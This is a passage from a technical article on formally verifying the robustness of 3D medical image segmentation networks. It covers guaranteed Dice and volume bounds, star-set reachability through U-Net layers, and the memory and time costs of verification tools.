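For a fixed number of changes, the score is lowest when all of them are removals, because a removal shrinks the overlap as well as the mask. Setting a = fn and b = 0 gives a bound that depends only on fragility:

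Dice against R ≥ 2 (1 − f) / (2 − f), for f below 1

A fragility of 0.1 guarantees a Dice score of at least 0.947, 0.2 guarantees 0.889, and 0.5 guarantees 0.667. At f = 1 or more, the whole organ might disappear and the bound is 0. The formula is its own inverse, so to guarantee a Dice score of d, f must be at most 2(1 − d)/(2 − d). A planner who wants a score of at least 0.9 can accept a fragility of up to 0.18.

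In the example, 150 of 1,000 voxels are undecided, so f = 0.15 and the bound is 0.919. The verifier also identifies where these voxels are, with 100 inside the reference mask and 50 outside. Using these two counts gives a slightly better bound, 2 × 900 / (900 + 50 + 1,000) = 0.923. Reporting only fragility loses this information, so the separate counts are worth publishing.

Volume is simpler. The mask must contain F and can't extend beyond F and U together, so

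|F| ≤ number of organ voxels ≤ |F| + |U|

For voxels of 5×5×4 mm, or 0.1 ml each, the example gives a range of 90 to 105 ml around the reference volume of 100 ml. Such a range would be useful in follow-up, because if a later scan of the same patient has a guaranteed range of 110 to 125 ml, the perturbations covered by the two proofs cannot account for all of the measured growth. However, a volume guarantee is weak evidence about shape, since the reference mask has exactly the right volume but misses 60 voxels of the organ and includes 60 outside it.

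### Why the true worst case is usually milder

These bounds are pessimistic for two reasons. First, the verifier leaves some voxels undecided even though no scan in X would change their labels. Second, the calculation bounds each voxel separately and then assumes that all the worst cases happen together, when there may be no single scan in X that produces them all. This second problem would remain even if every voxel's range were exact.

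Suppose the perturbation in the example is a brightness shift, where darkening the scan can remove the 100 undecided voxels inside the reference mask and brightening it can add the 50 outside. No scan is both darker and brighter than the reference, so the worst case comes from darkening alone. It gives a Dice score of 2 × 900 / (900 + 1,000) = 0.947 against the reference mask, while the voxel-by-voxel bound is 0.923. If the verifier is precise enough, splitting X at zero shift removes this gap. The verifier would prove 0.947 for the darker half and 0.976 for the brighter half, and the lower of the two holds for the whole set. The volume range is already exact here if all the voxels in each group can change together, because its two ends come from different scans.

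For an L-infinity box, splitting helps much less because there are so many directions to split. Neighbouring labels still depend on many of the same input voxels, so a change that flips one label may keep another from flipping. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021) accounts for this by defining robustness in terms of the largest number of pixels that a single perturbation within a fixed L-infinity limit can turn from correct to incorrect. This number cannot exceed the count of pixels that could turn incorrect if each had its own perturbation, and it may be far smaller.

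Computing a joint bound is harder, though star sets keep the information that it needs. Let pᵢ be 1 if the network labels voxel i as organ and 0 otherwise, and let gᵢ be the same for the ground truth. Multiplying out the fraction turns "Dice is at least d" into

Σ pᵢ (2gᵢ − d) ≥ d |G|

This inequality is linear in the labels. The scores behind the labels are linear functions of the star set's shared weights, so an optimiser could search for weights that violate the inequality, using one yes-or-no variable for each undecided voxel. If it found none, the property would hold, and the bound would be at least as good as the one from separate counts. This may be practical for 150 undecided voxels but probably isn't for tens of thousands, since each variable can double the number of cases.

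### Boundary errors and lost lesions

A guaranteed Dice score, like an ordinary one, ignores where the errors lie. The verdicts do record where they can lie, because every possible mask lies between two known ones:

F ⊆ P ⊆ F ∪ U

Any requirement that can only get harder to meet as the mask grows, such as "the mask stays at least 5 mm from the spinal cord", only needs to be checked on F ∪ U. A requirement that can only get harder to meet as the mask shrinks, such as "the mask covers the core of the tumour", only needs to be checked on F.

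The two masks together also bound the Hausdorff distance, a common measure of boundary error. It is the larger of two figures: the greatest distance from any voxel of the mask to the ground truth, which is largest for F ∪ U, and the greatest distance from any voxel of the ground truth to the mask, which is largest for F. Two distance calculations therefore give a guaranteed maximum, unless F is empty. The two masks do not determine whether a blood vessel stays in one piece, because adding voxels to a mask can either join fragments or create new ones.

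Small lesions need a separate requirement. Suppose the reference mask contains one lesion of 5,000 voxels and another of 50, and the verifier certifies everything except the small lesion. Fragility is then 0.01 and the guaranteed Dice score is 0.995, even though the small lesion may be missing from the output mask. A better property requires F to contain at least a stated share of the voxels of each separate lesion in the reference mask. Massena and colleagues do something similar for polyps in endoscopy images. For a connected patch of pixels that the network labels as polyp, they compute how large a perturbation would have to be before 90% of the patch could change. One can also guard against false lesions by requiring that no undecided voxel lie more than a few millimetres from a certified one.

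Dice also combines missed tissue and extra tissue into one score, although they have different consequences. If missed tumour is the main concern, a more relevant measure is the share of the ground truth that the mask is guaranteed to cover, |F ∩ G| / |G|. In the example this is 86%, compared with 94% for the reference mask.

### Stability is not correctness

Suppose a patient has two kidneys of equal size and the network outlines one perfectly but labels the other as background. The Dice score against the correct segmentation is 2/3. If the verifier certifies every voxel as unchanged, then fragility is 0, the robustness value is 100% and the guaranteed Dice score against the reference mask is 1. These figures are correct, but the network still misses one kidney in every scan in X. Conversely, an undecided or changed voxel is not necessarily a fault, because a change may correct a wrong reference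 label.

Published definitions don't always distinguish correctness from stability. Pal and colleagues describe robust pixels as those that keep their correct classification, but their formula for the robustness value doesn't use ground truth. They define robust IoU against the ground truth in one place and against the network's original output in another, so readers need to know which mask a reported robust IoU refers to. Massena and colleagues measure stability separately because measuring accuracy under perturbation requires ground truth, which is unavailable when the network is in use.

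On annotated test scans it is possible to report both. Even if a paper gives only the fragility, the reference mask's overlap with the ground truth is enough for a rough bound. At most fn voxels can change, and the worst outcome is that all of them are correctly labelled organ voxels that disappear from the mask:

Dice against G ≥ 2 (|R ∩ G| − fn) / (n − fn + |G|)

as long as fn is no greater than |R ∩ G|. In the example, the result is 2 × 790 / 1,850 = 0.854, lower than the 0.878 that the full set of verdicts gives. All the bounds against G also assume that the ground truth is the same for every scan in X. That is reasonable for noise or a change in brightness, which leave the anatomy where it was, but not for a perturbation that moves or deforms the organ.

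For a new patient, the certificate can at first cover only stability. Once a physician has checked and corrected the mask, the corrected mask can replace G, and the existing verdicts then give a guaranteed Dice score against it without rerunning the verifier.

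## Computing the reachable masks layer by layer

Whether a verifier can certify a voxel's label depends on the range of scores the voxel can have over the whole perturbation set. Set-based verifiers find this range by passing a star set through the network one layer at a time, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. As before, the star set has an anchor c, generators v₁ to vₘ and weights α that must satisfy Pα ≤ q.

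Its name depends on the shape of the arrays. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ImageStar, whose anchor and generators are 2D images with one or more channels. The TensorStar of Stuart and Duggirala uses 3D arrays. The VolumeStar, part of the NNV toolbox of Tumlin and colleagues, uses 4D arrays, which for a scan have three position axes and one channel axis. All three use the same underlying algorithm.

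### Layers that a star passes through exactly

An affine layer multiplies its input by fixed weights W and adds a constant b. Applied to any element of a star, it gives

W(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ

The result is another star. Its anchor is the layer's output for c, including the constant, and its generators are the outputs for v₁ to vₘ without the constant. The constraints don't change. The new star contains exactly the layer's possible outputs, so the verifier loses no precision over any number of consecutive affine layers.

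For example, take three neighbouring voxels with values 5, 5 and 5 + α, and a kernel with weights −1, 0 and 1 and constant 2. The anchor (5, 5, 5) gives 2 and the generator (0, 0, 1) gives 1, so the output is 2 + α. If the tool also added the constant to the generator, it would incorrectly get 2 + 3α.

The other affine layers of a U-Net work the same way. Transposed convolution, the up-convolution in the U-Net's second half, turns a generator that is 1 at one coarse voxel into one with a copy of the kernel in the corresponding block of finer voxels. Average pooling replaces each block with its mean, in the anchor and in every generator. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics multiplies each channel by s and adds t, so the anchor c becomes sc + t and each generator v becomes sv. According to VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, NNV merges this step into the preceding convolution,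 so it needs no separate treatment.

Keeping the generators in the shape of a scan matters for efficiency. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* notes that flattening them into vectors would turn convolution into multiplication by a dense matrix. For one channel of 32×32×32 voxels, that matrix would have more than a billion entries, compared with 27 weights in a 3×3×3 kernel.

### ReLU, one voxel at a time

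ReLU is not affine over a set that includes both negative and positive inputs. For each voxel i, the verifier therefore begins by finding the lowest value l and the highest value u of

xᵢ = cᵢ + α₁v₁ᵢ + … + αₘvₘᵢ, subject to Pα ≤ q

Each of these is a linear program, the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. The next step depends on the signs:

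- If l ≥ 0, ReLU never changes the voxel, so the verifier keeps its entries.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, so the verifier sets the voxel's entry to 0 in the anchor and in every generator.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier introduces a new variable β for its output.

In the negative case, only the entries for that voxel become 0. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* mentions setting a generator column to zero, but in its notation a column is an entire generator, so zeroing it would wrongly erase the effect of one weight on every voxel.

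In the unstable case, the graph of the output against the input has a flat piece from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising piece from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains both pieces is the triangle with these three points as corners. Two of its sides give β ≥ 0 and β ≥ x. The remaining side joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it has slope u/(u − l) and reaches zero at x = l:

β ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

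Tran and colleagues and Stuart and Duggirala both illustrate this with a voxel whose value is −1 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2. Here l = −3 and u = 1, so the upper side is 1 × (−1 + α + 3)/4 and the constraints are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α, β ≤ (α + 2)/4

The verifier then sets the voxel's old entries, −1 in the anchor and 1 in the generator, to 0. It adds a generator that is 1 at this voxel and 0 elsewhere, with β as its weight.

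The general formula printed by Stuart and Duggirala is β ≤ ux/(u − l), which omits the −l from the numerator. This is probably a misprint, since their worked example includes the term, but copying it into code would be a serious error. In the example, it would require β ≤ (−1 + α)/4, which contradicts β ≥ −1 + α when the input is positive and β ≥ 0 when it is negative. Only α = 1 would remain, so the verifier would claim to prove properties of the whole set after examining a single scan.

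The correct triangle contains some outputs that the network cannot produce. At α = 1, the true output is 0, but β can be as large as 0.75. The gap is widest at x = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l), so a unit whose input range only just crosses zero adds little error. If the range were −3 to 0.01, the gap would be less than 0.01.

The new constraints also record how β depends on α, which helps in later layers. Suppose a neighbouring voxel has the value 3 + α. This is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Suppose the next layer computes

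z = 2.1 + β − 0.5(3 + α)

A linear program over the star gives z a range of 0.1 to 1.6. This range is exact because a weighted sum has its extremes at corners of the triangle, and all three corners are outputs the ReLU can produce. Since z is always positive, the next ReLU is stable. If the verifier used only the separate bounds of 0 to 1 for β and −2 to 2 for α, it would compute a range of −0.4 to 2.6 and would have to relax another unstable ReLU.

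Solving two linear programs for every voxel in every layer is slow, so Tran and colleagues first estimate each range from the lowest and highest values of the individual variables. The estimate always contains the true range, so a unit is stable if its estimate lies on one side of zero. The verifier then solves linear programs only for the remaining units. In the first ReLU layer after an L-infinity box, the estimates are exact because no constraint links one variable to another yet.

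### Splitting the set, or solving fewer linear programs

An exact method avoids the triangle by splitting the star in two. In the example, one piece has the extra constraint α ≥ 1 and the output −1 + α, while the other has α ≤ 1 and the output 0. The verifier passes each piece through the rest of the network separately and discards any piece whose constraints contradict one another. With n unstable units, it can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. A voxel's label is certain only if it is the same in all the pieces.

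Every remaining piece consists of real outputs, so a violation in any piece is a real counterexample. Tran and colleagues tested this on VGG19, a large photograph classifier, using pictures of a bell pepper that an adversarial attack had partly altered. At 98% of the attack's full strength, the exact method found altered images that the network classified as a strawberry. The approximate method returned "unknown" for the same set.

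*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* reduces computation by letting the user choose what share of the linear programs to solve. In NNV, this setting ranges from 0, which solves all of them, to 1, which uses only the estimated ranges. Variants of the method choose which units to solve linear programs for by, for example, the width of the estimated range or the area of the triangle.

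The method stays sound with a wider range because the larger triangle still contains the true outputs. If the estimate in the example were −4 to 2 instead of −3 to 1, the upper side would be (x + 4)/3, and the gap at x = 0 would grow from 0.75 to 1.33. A verifier that solves no linear programs inside the network still outputs a star with all its triangle constraints, so linear programs at the last layer can recover some of the lost precision.

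The choice made a large difference on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Tumlin and colleagues ran three versions of the star method on 20 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact method proved 8 and timed out on 9. The approximate method proved 10 and left 7 undecided. Relaxed reachability with half of the linear programs proved only 1 and left 17 undecided. But on 50 problems from another benchmark, all three versions proved 32. If a relaxed run leaves many voxels undecided, it is therefore worth trying the full approximate method before drawing conclusions about the network.

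### Joining the two halves of the U-Net

The main path goes through more ReLUs before a skip connection attaches its copy of earlier values, so the main path's star has all the copy's variables and usually some new ones.

To join the stars precisely, the verifier keeps their shared variables. For each shared variable, it stacks the copy's generator and the main path's generator into one larger generator. For a variable found only in the main path, it fills the copy's channels with zeros. The main path's constraints already include the copy's, so they apply to the joined star unchanged. Stuart and Duggirala call this the variable-preserving method.

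They also describe a variable-renaming method, which gives the copy fresh variables with the same constraints. The joined set is still sound because it contains every real combination of values, but it also contains combinations whose halves come from different scans. Under a brightness shift, for instance, the fine detail might come from a darkened scan and the coarse features from a brightened one.

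In the earlier example, suppose 3 + α arrives through the skip connection and β through the main path, and the next convolution computes z. With shared variables, z still ranges from 0.1 to 1.6. Renaming turns 3 + α into 3 + γ, where γ lies between −2 and 2 but is independent of β. The range widens to −0.4 to 2.6, which crosses zero, so a stable ReLU becomes unstable. Renaming especially affects perturbation sets with few variables, because their advantage comes from how voxels change together.

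Renaming also adds variables. If the copy has k₁ variables and the main path has k₂, the joined star has k₁ + k₂ instead of k₂. Stuart and Duggirala say they drop all-zero generators and rename the variables to make the array operations more efficient, but this may make their computed ranges wider than the TensorStar representation requires. A tool could save the same memory by storing only the nonzero part of each generator and recording which variable it belongs to.

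### Stars compared with intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Other verifiers store less information about the set, which makes each layer faster to compute but can widen the ranges. Interval bound propagation, described earlier, stores the least.

A zonotope has an anchor and generators like a star, but each weight can vary freely between −1 and 1, as VeriVITAL's *Set Representations* defines it. Without further constraints on the weights, it cannot represent a triangle. A common solution is to replace the triangle with a parallelogram that has two sides parallel to the triangle's upper side. In the example this gives

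(−1 + α)/4 ≤ β ≤ (α + 2)/4

The lower line is negative for most values of α, although a ReLU's output is never negative. In return, the verifier needs no linear programs, because a voxel's range is its anchor value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries.

Linear bound propagation, the approach of CROWN and DeepPoly, bounds the output of each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle, and the lower line can be sx for any slope s between 0 and 1, where x is the ReLU's input. To bound an output score, the verifier substitutes these lines into the formula for the score and works backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. If the inputs range over a box, the signs of the coefficients in the resulting linear function determine where it reaches its minimum and maximum.

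The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It can also split unstable ReLUs and include the resulting constraints in the bound, which makes it complete if it has enough time. (The letters in its name refer to the slopes and to the multipliers for the split constraints. They have nothing to do with the star variables above.)

The table applies each method to z and to a second quantity, d. Suppose two channels both contain −1 + α before the ReLU, and the next layer computes d by subtracting one channel from the other. The true value of d is always 0.

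| Method | What it stores | Range of z | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | Several stars, each with fixed ReLU signs | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0 |
| Approximate star | Anchor, generators and linear constraints | 0.1 to 1.6 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | Two lines for each unstable ReLU | 0.1 to 1.6 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | Two lines for each unstable ReLU | −0.4 to 1.6 | −1 to 1 |
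| Zonotope | Anchor and generators | −0.15 to 1.6 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Intervals | Two numbers for each voxel and channel | −0.4 to 2.6 | −1 to 1 |

The approximate star fails on d because it gives the two ReLU outputs separate variables. At α = 1, one can be 0.75 while the other is 0. Solving the linear programs exactly doesn't help, since the error comes from relaxing each unit separately. In a deep network with many unstable units, these errors add up.

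If all the methods start from the same l and u at each unstable unit, the approximate star never gives a wider range than linear bounds, zonotopes or intervals, though linear bounds with the best slopes can match it. Neither zonotopes nor intervals always give the narrower range. The zonotope gives a narrower range for z, but its range for β is −0.75 to 1, while intervals give 0 to 1.

Tran and colleagues compared approximate ImageStars with their own implementations of DeepPoly and a zonotope method. For each of three classifiers, they used 100 images of handwritten digits and darkened the bright pixels, using the same construction as Stuart and Duggirala's "darkening" set. For the hardest setting on the small network, ImageStars proved 71 images robust and DeepPoly proved 65. On the medium network, which is deeper, ImageStars proved 88 and DeepPoly 38. The zonotope method could not prove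 robustness for any of the networks. On VGG16 and VGG19, where the input sets were extremely small, ImageStars and DeepPoly proved the same number of cases.

These results favour stars over linear bounds with fixed slopes, but they do not show that stars are tighter than α,β-CROWN, which optimises the slopes and can also split. Stars have another advantage for segmentation, because the verifier can compute the output star once and use it to bound any voxel's score, the difference between two scores or a sum over a region. Linear bound propagation has to work backwards from each of these quantities separately, although a GPU can process many of them together.

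### Max pooling and instance normalisation

The output of max pooling depends on which voxel in the block is largest, and this may vary within the set. Tran and colleagues give an example with a 2×2 block containing the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, where α again lies between −2 and 2. Only the first two can be the maximum, and they are equal at α = −1. An exact method splits the star there. The approximate method adds a variable β with

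β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, β ≤ 6

The constant upper limit makes this approximation crude. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can be as large as 6. A tighter bound comes from writing the maximum of two numbers as a ReLU:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

With a = 4 + α and b = 3, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, and the triangle relaxation guarantees that the maximum is at most 3 + 0.75(α + 2). This bound is exact at both ends, where it equals 3 (α = −2) and 6 (α = 2). A 2×2×2 block needs seven such comparisons, and each one with an uncertain sign adds a variable.

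Designing the network without max pooling is simpler. The 2021 paper on relaxed reachability reports that average pooling, transposed convolution and a few ReLU layers gave 2D segmentation networks that were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. Changing the pooling in an existing network usually requires retraining, and a proof for the new network does not apply to the old one.

Instance normalisation is harder to avoid. It subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the current scan. nnU-Net, a widely used framework that configures U-Nets for medical images, applies it by default. The batch normalisation of Çiçek and colleagues recomputes its statistics from each new scan, so it performs the same operation when the network processes one scan at a time.

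Subtracting the mean is affine, so the verifier subtracts each channel's own mean from that channel, both in the anchor and in every generator. If a brightness shift changes every voxel in a channel by the same amount, its generator becomes zero at this step and the fault disappears. In practice, zero padding at the edges of the volume often makes the generator slightly uneven, so a small effect remains.

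Dividing by the standard deviation is not affine, because the divisor depends on every voxel in the channel. One sound approach is to bound the divisor above and below over the set, then relax the division at each voxel. This requires a new variable for every voxel whose result depends on the divisor, whereas ReLU requires one only for unstable units. For 16 channels of 32×32×32 voxels, one normalisation layer could add 524,288 variables. If the verifier also treats the divisor as independent at each voxel, it ignores the constraint that all voxels in a channel share the same divisor.

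Freezing the mean and standard deviation at their values for the reference scan would make the normalisation layer affine but also change the network. The proof would apply to the clinical system only if that system used the same frozen values for every scan in the set. Training with batch normalisation and then fixing its statistics avoids this problem.

### From output scores to labels

The last convolution gives a star of scores, and the verifier can skip the softmax after it. With two classes and a threshold, the verifier solves two linear programs per voxel to find the lowest and highest score, then compares both with the threshold. Stuart and Duggirala call a voxel "unstable" if its range includes values on both sides of the threshold. This is the "undecided" verdict described earlier and is unrelated to an unstable ReLU.

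With several classes, the verifier can use the star to bound the differences between class scores. To prove that a voxel is always labeled kidney, it finds the highest possible value of each other class's score, including background, minus the kidney score. If all these values are negative, the proof succeeds.

If the highest difference is positive, the linear program also returns the weights at which it occurs. The verifier can use the weights of the original generators to construct a scan in X and run the network on it once. If the label changes, the scan is a real counterexample and the voxel is known to be fragile. Otherwise, the voxel remains undecided, because the violation may exist only in the over-approximation.

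### The layers that VolumeStar supports

According to its documentation, NNV3 does not support a standard 3D U-Net from end to end. *ImageStar & VolumeStar* lists four kinds of layer that a VolumeStar can pass through: 3D convolution, 3D average pooling, ReLU and other activation layers, and flattening. These are enough for many classifiers. VeriVITAL's *Layer Types*, a list of all 48 layers in NNV, includes transposed convolution only in one and two dimensions and max pooling only in two. The table compares NNV3's layer support with the operations that Stuart and Duggirala describe for TensorStars.

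| Part of a 3D U-Net | NNV3 | TensorStar |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| 3D average pooling | Yes | Not described |
| 3D max pooling | No, 2D only | No, removed from the network |
| 3D transposed convolution | No, 1D and 2D only | Yes |
| Joining channels at a skip connection | General layer, 3D use not documented | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | General layer, 3D use not documented | Not described |
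| Instance normalisation | No | Not described |

Transposed convolution is affine, so its effect on a star can be computed exactly, and its absence from NNV is a gap only in the software. A network could instead use NNV's general upsampling layer followed by a 3D convolution. The documentation does not specify whether the upsampling layer accepts volumes, so a user would have to test it or write a new layer.

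A comparison of 14 tools in *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists NNV3 as the only one that supports 3D data. It lists α,β-CROWN as partially supporting segmentation and not supporting 3D data. NNV's developers compiled the comparison, which omits the TensorStar verifier. NNV3's "yes" for 3D data should be read as support for 3D classifiers, and its separate "yes" for segmentation refers to 2D images.

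A 3D network must be imported with its axes in the right order. *Set Representations* describes a VolumeStar as height × width × depth × channels in its overview but as height × width × channels × frames in its definition, where "frames" can mean depth. If the order is wrong, the tool may report an error or verify a network that treats slices as channels. Before starting a proof, the user should run the reference scan through the imported network and check that every voxel's score matches the one from the original software.

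## How cost grows with the size of the scan

A verifier needs memory to store a star's generators and time to solve the linear programs that bound each ReLU's input. Each unstable ReLU adds to both. The memory for generators, the time for linear programs, and the extra memory and time for unstable ReLUs all grow with the size of the scan. Which of the three becomes too large first depends largely on the perturbation set.

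For a layer with c channels of N voxels each, a star with m generators contains (m + 1)cN numbers if the tool stores them all. The next ReLU layer needs up to 2cN linear programs, each with m variables. If the verifier relaxes an unstable ReLU, it adds a variable and three constraints. If it splits the ReLU instead, the number of stars can double. Each added variable is another generator to store and makes later linear programs larger. When Stuart and Duggirala widened a patch perturbation on one scan from one voxel to three, the final number of generators rose 19-fold, from 58 to 1,118, and the running time rose about 200-fold.

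### Why exact verification can take exponential time

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether there is a counterexample, an input that satisfies one list of linear constraints and whose output satisfies another. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

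Verification is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic. Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and 1 − a is "not a". If a can take any value from 0 to 1, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so an output constraint can force a to be true or false. A network built from these pieces can represent any list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Finding values that satisfy the whole list is an NP-complete problem, and a verifier that could always find a counterexample quickly would solve this problem quickly.

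The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that a particular kidney network is hard to verify. If the perturbation set is so small that no ReLU is unstable, the exact method never splits and takes no more computation than the approximate one.

Approximate methods can still run in polynomial time despite the theorem. They solve at most two linear programs per ReLU, and each can be solved in polynomial time. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time method that is both sound and complete, so any sound polynomial-time method must leave some true properties undecided. Even polynomial growth can make a method impractical, as the memory needed for a box shows.

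### The memory for a whole-volume box

An L-infinity box over a volume of N voxels has N generators with N entries each. Stored as 32-bit (4-byte) numbers, these take 4N² bytes per channel. N is the cube of the side length in voxels, so memory grows with the sixth power of the side length, and doubling the side length multiplies memory by 64. The table compares the box with a star that has a single generator, such as a brightness shift. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes, a petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and an exabyte (EB) is a billion gigabytes.

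| Voxels per side | Box, 1 channel | Box, 16 channels | One generator, 16 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 GB | 69 GB | 4 MB |
| 128 | 17.6 TB | 281 TB | 268 MB |
| 512 | 72 PB | 1.2 EB | 17 GB |

The 16-channel columns matter because the first convolution already turns each generator into one copy per channel. Stuart and Duggirala's machine had 24 GB of GPU memory and 256 GB of main memory. A one-channel box would fit in GPU memory up to 42 voxels per side and in main memory up to 63. With 16 channels, the limits fall to 26 and 39.

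Convolution treats each generator separately, so a tool can convolve them in batches and keep the rest on disk. But bounding a voxel's value requires that voxel's entry from every generator. Batching therefore reduces memory use but adds a very large amount of disk reading and writing.

The table also leaves out the variables that ReLU adds. In the extreme case, every ReLU in a 16-channel layer of 32×32×32 voxels is unstable, and the layer replaces the original generators with 524,288 new ones. Storing those in full would take 1.1 TB instead of 69 GB.

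### Sets that start with one generator

A beam-hardening set starts with one generator regardless of scan size, so nearly all its growth comes from unstable ReLUs. In the three beam-hardening runs that finished, Stuart and Duggirala's stars ended with 821 to 1,278 generators. The network performs about 460,000 ReLU operations, so fewer than 0.3% of them can have added a variable. Some of the added generators may come from renaming variables at the skip connections.

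Verification of a wider set, in which the centre darkened by 50 to 150 grey levels over several layers of the volume, ran out of memory on all three scans. The paper suggests two possible causes, the stored TensorStar and the linear programs. A rough calculation shows that the linear programs alone could exhaust the memory. Relaxing 20,000 ReLUs, less than 5% of the total, produces 60,000 constraints on about 20,000 variables. In the 64-bit numbers that solvers normally use, a full table of coefficients takes 9.6 GB, and 32 parallel processes with a copy each would need 307 GB.

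For a set with one unknown, splitting may take less computation than relaxing. In the first ReLU layer, each unit's input is an affine function of the unknown darkening δ, so it changes sign at most once. If n units are unstable, they split the range of δ into at most n + 1 pieces, far fewer than the general limit of 2ⁿ. Within each piece every ReLU is affine, so the star keeps its single generator, and checking the two ends of the piece gives the exact range of every voxel without a linear program.

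Later layers can cut each piece again, and in the worst case the numbers of pieces multiply from layer to layer. But if each of 820 unstable units changed sign only once over the whole range, there would be 821 pieces. Pushing an anchor and a generator through the network for each piece would take about as much computation as segmenting 1,600 scans, and the verdicts would be exact. Stuart and Duggirala used only the approximate method, so whether their network behaves this well is unknown. The advantage shrinks quickly with more unknowns. With two, n units can cut the set into about n²/2 pieces in the first layer alone. The third-order bias field described earlier has 128 unknowns in three dimensions, because the exponents of u, v and w each run from 0 to 3, which gives each of its two polynomials 4×4×4 coefficients.

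### What faster code has gained

The TensorStar verifier runs convolutions on a GPU and solves the linear programs in parallel on a 32-core processor. It can solve them in parallel because the bounds for different voxels in a layer don't depend on one another. To keep the processes from waiting for each other, the programmers put the anchor, generators and constraints in shared memory and gave each process its own place to write results.

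Stuart and Duggirala report an average speed-up of 10.79 over eleven darkening and patch runs. This figure is the total time without acceleration divided by the total time with it, so long runs count for more. Nine of the runs were 7 to 9 times faster with acceleration. The longest run had the largest speed-up, a factor of 19, which cut its time from 38 hours to just under two.

Verification could probably be made faster still. The easiest runs took 44 minutes even though one of their stars ended with only 18 generators, which means that hardly any ReLU was unstable. Those runs solved 920,000 linear programs, two for each of 460,000 ReLUs, and almost all were for units whose sign never changes. In such easy cases, estimating the ranges first, as the ImageStar method does, would avoid most of them.

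However, a constant-factor speed-up allows only a limited increase in scan size. If running time grew only with the number of voxels, a speed-up of 10.79 would allow 70 voxels per side instead of 32. For a box, where the verifier has to combine N generators at each of N voxels, it would allow 47.

Stuart and Duggirala aim to verify scans of 512×512×512 voxels and estimate that this needs at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels as the scans they used, so the estimate is reasonable for a set whose number of generators stays the same. A box over the whole scan would take almost 17 million times as much memory, because its number of generators grows with the number of voxels.

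Clinical networks are also wider. A single layer with 16 channels at 32×32×32 voxels has 524,288 ReLUs, more than the whole network in the TensorStar experiments. The paper acknowledges that U-Nets of this size are not fully in clinical use.

### Storing only the nonzero entries

Most entries in the generators of a box are zero at first, so storing every entry wastes memory. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a verification tool with a sparse version of the ImageStar, called SparseImageStar. It flattens each generator into a column and stores only the nonzero values and their positions. Convolution depends on which pixels are neighbours, and flattening normally loses that information. StarV recovers it by calculating how each stored position shifts under the kernel, without rebuilding the full image.

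When StarV verified VGG16, a large image classifier, against an attack on 20 pixels of a photograph, the sparse sets needed at most 38.91 MB of memory, while ordinary ImageStars needed up to 0.59 GB. The paper reports an 18-fold improvement, although these two figures give about 15. For attacks on 200, 400, 1,000 and 3,000 pixels, ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory on a machine with 126 GB. The verifier nnenum proved only the 200- and 400-pixel cases, and α,β-CROWN reached the 12-hour limit on all four. StarV proved all four cases with its faster sparse format, taking a little over two hours for 3,000 pixels.

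In these tests each attacked pixel could change by only a thousandth of a grey level, so the star for 3,000 pixels ended with just 4,871 variables. Sparse storage reduces the memory per generator but not the number of unstable ReLUs, so a realistic noise level could still produce far too many variables.

The generators also gain nonzero entries as they pass through a U-Net. A generator with one nonzero entry has 27 per channel after a 3×3×3 convolution and 125 after a second. For a box over 128×128×128 voxels, the values after two convolutions with 16 channels would take about 17 GB, compared with 281 TB for full storage. The early layers are therefore feasible, even though the positions of the nonzero entries must also be stored. By the last layer of the 3D U-Net of Çiçek and colleagues, however, one input voxel can affect a block of labels about 88 voxels on a side. If every entry in that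 block were nonzero, the values would take 5.7 TB per channel, about a third of full storage. On a volume of 32×32×32 voxels, the block covers the whole volume, so sparse storage would save nothing.

ReLU undoes part of this filling because it clears the entries of voxels that are always negative and leaves a single new entry for each unstable voxel. How sparse the sets stay therefore depends on the network and the scan. On small handwritten-digit classifiers, the sparse formats were sometimes slower than ordinary ImageStars, taking 0.53 seconds compared with 0.19 in one setting. StarV's list of supported layers does not include 3D convolution, so a user would have to add it before trying the method on volumes.

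### How 2D segmentation networks compare

Verifiers also run out of memory on ordinary 2D networks. Hashemi and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks, and both tools failed this way on all three. The machine had 48 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of main memory.

| Network | Images | Input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | Chest X-rays | 512×512, 1 channel | 14.8 million |
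| UNet2 | Retinal scans | 304×304, 1 channel | 5.5 million |
| BiSeNet | Street scenes | 720×960, 3 channels | 12.5 million |

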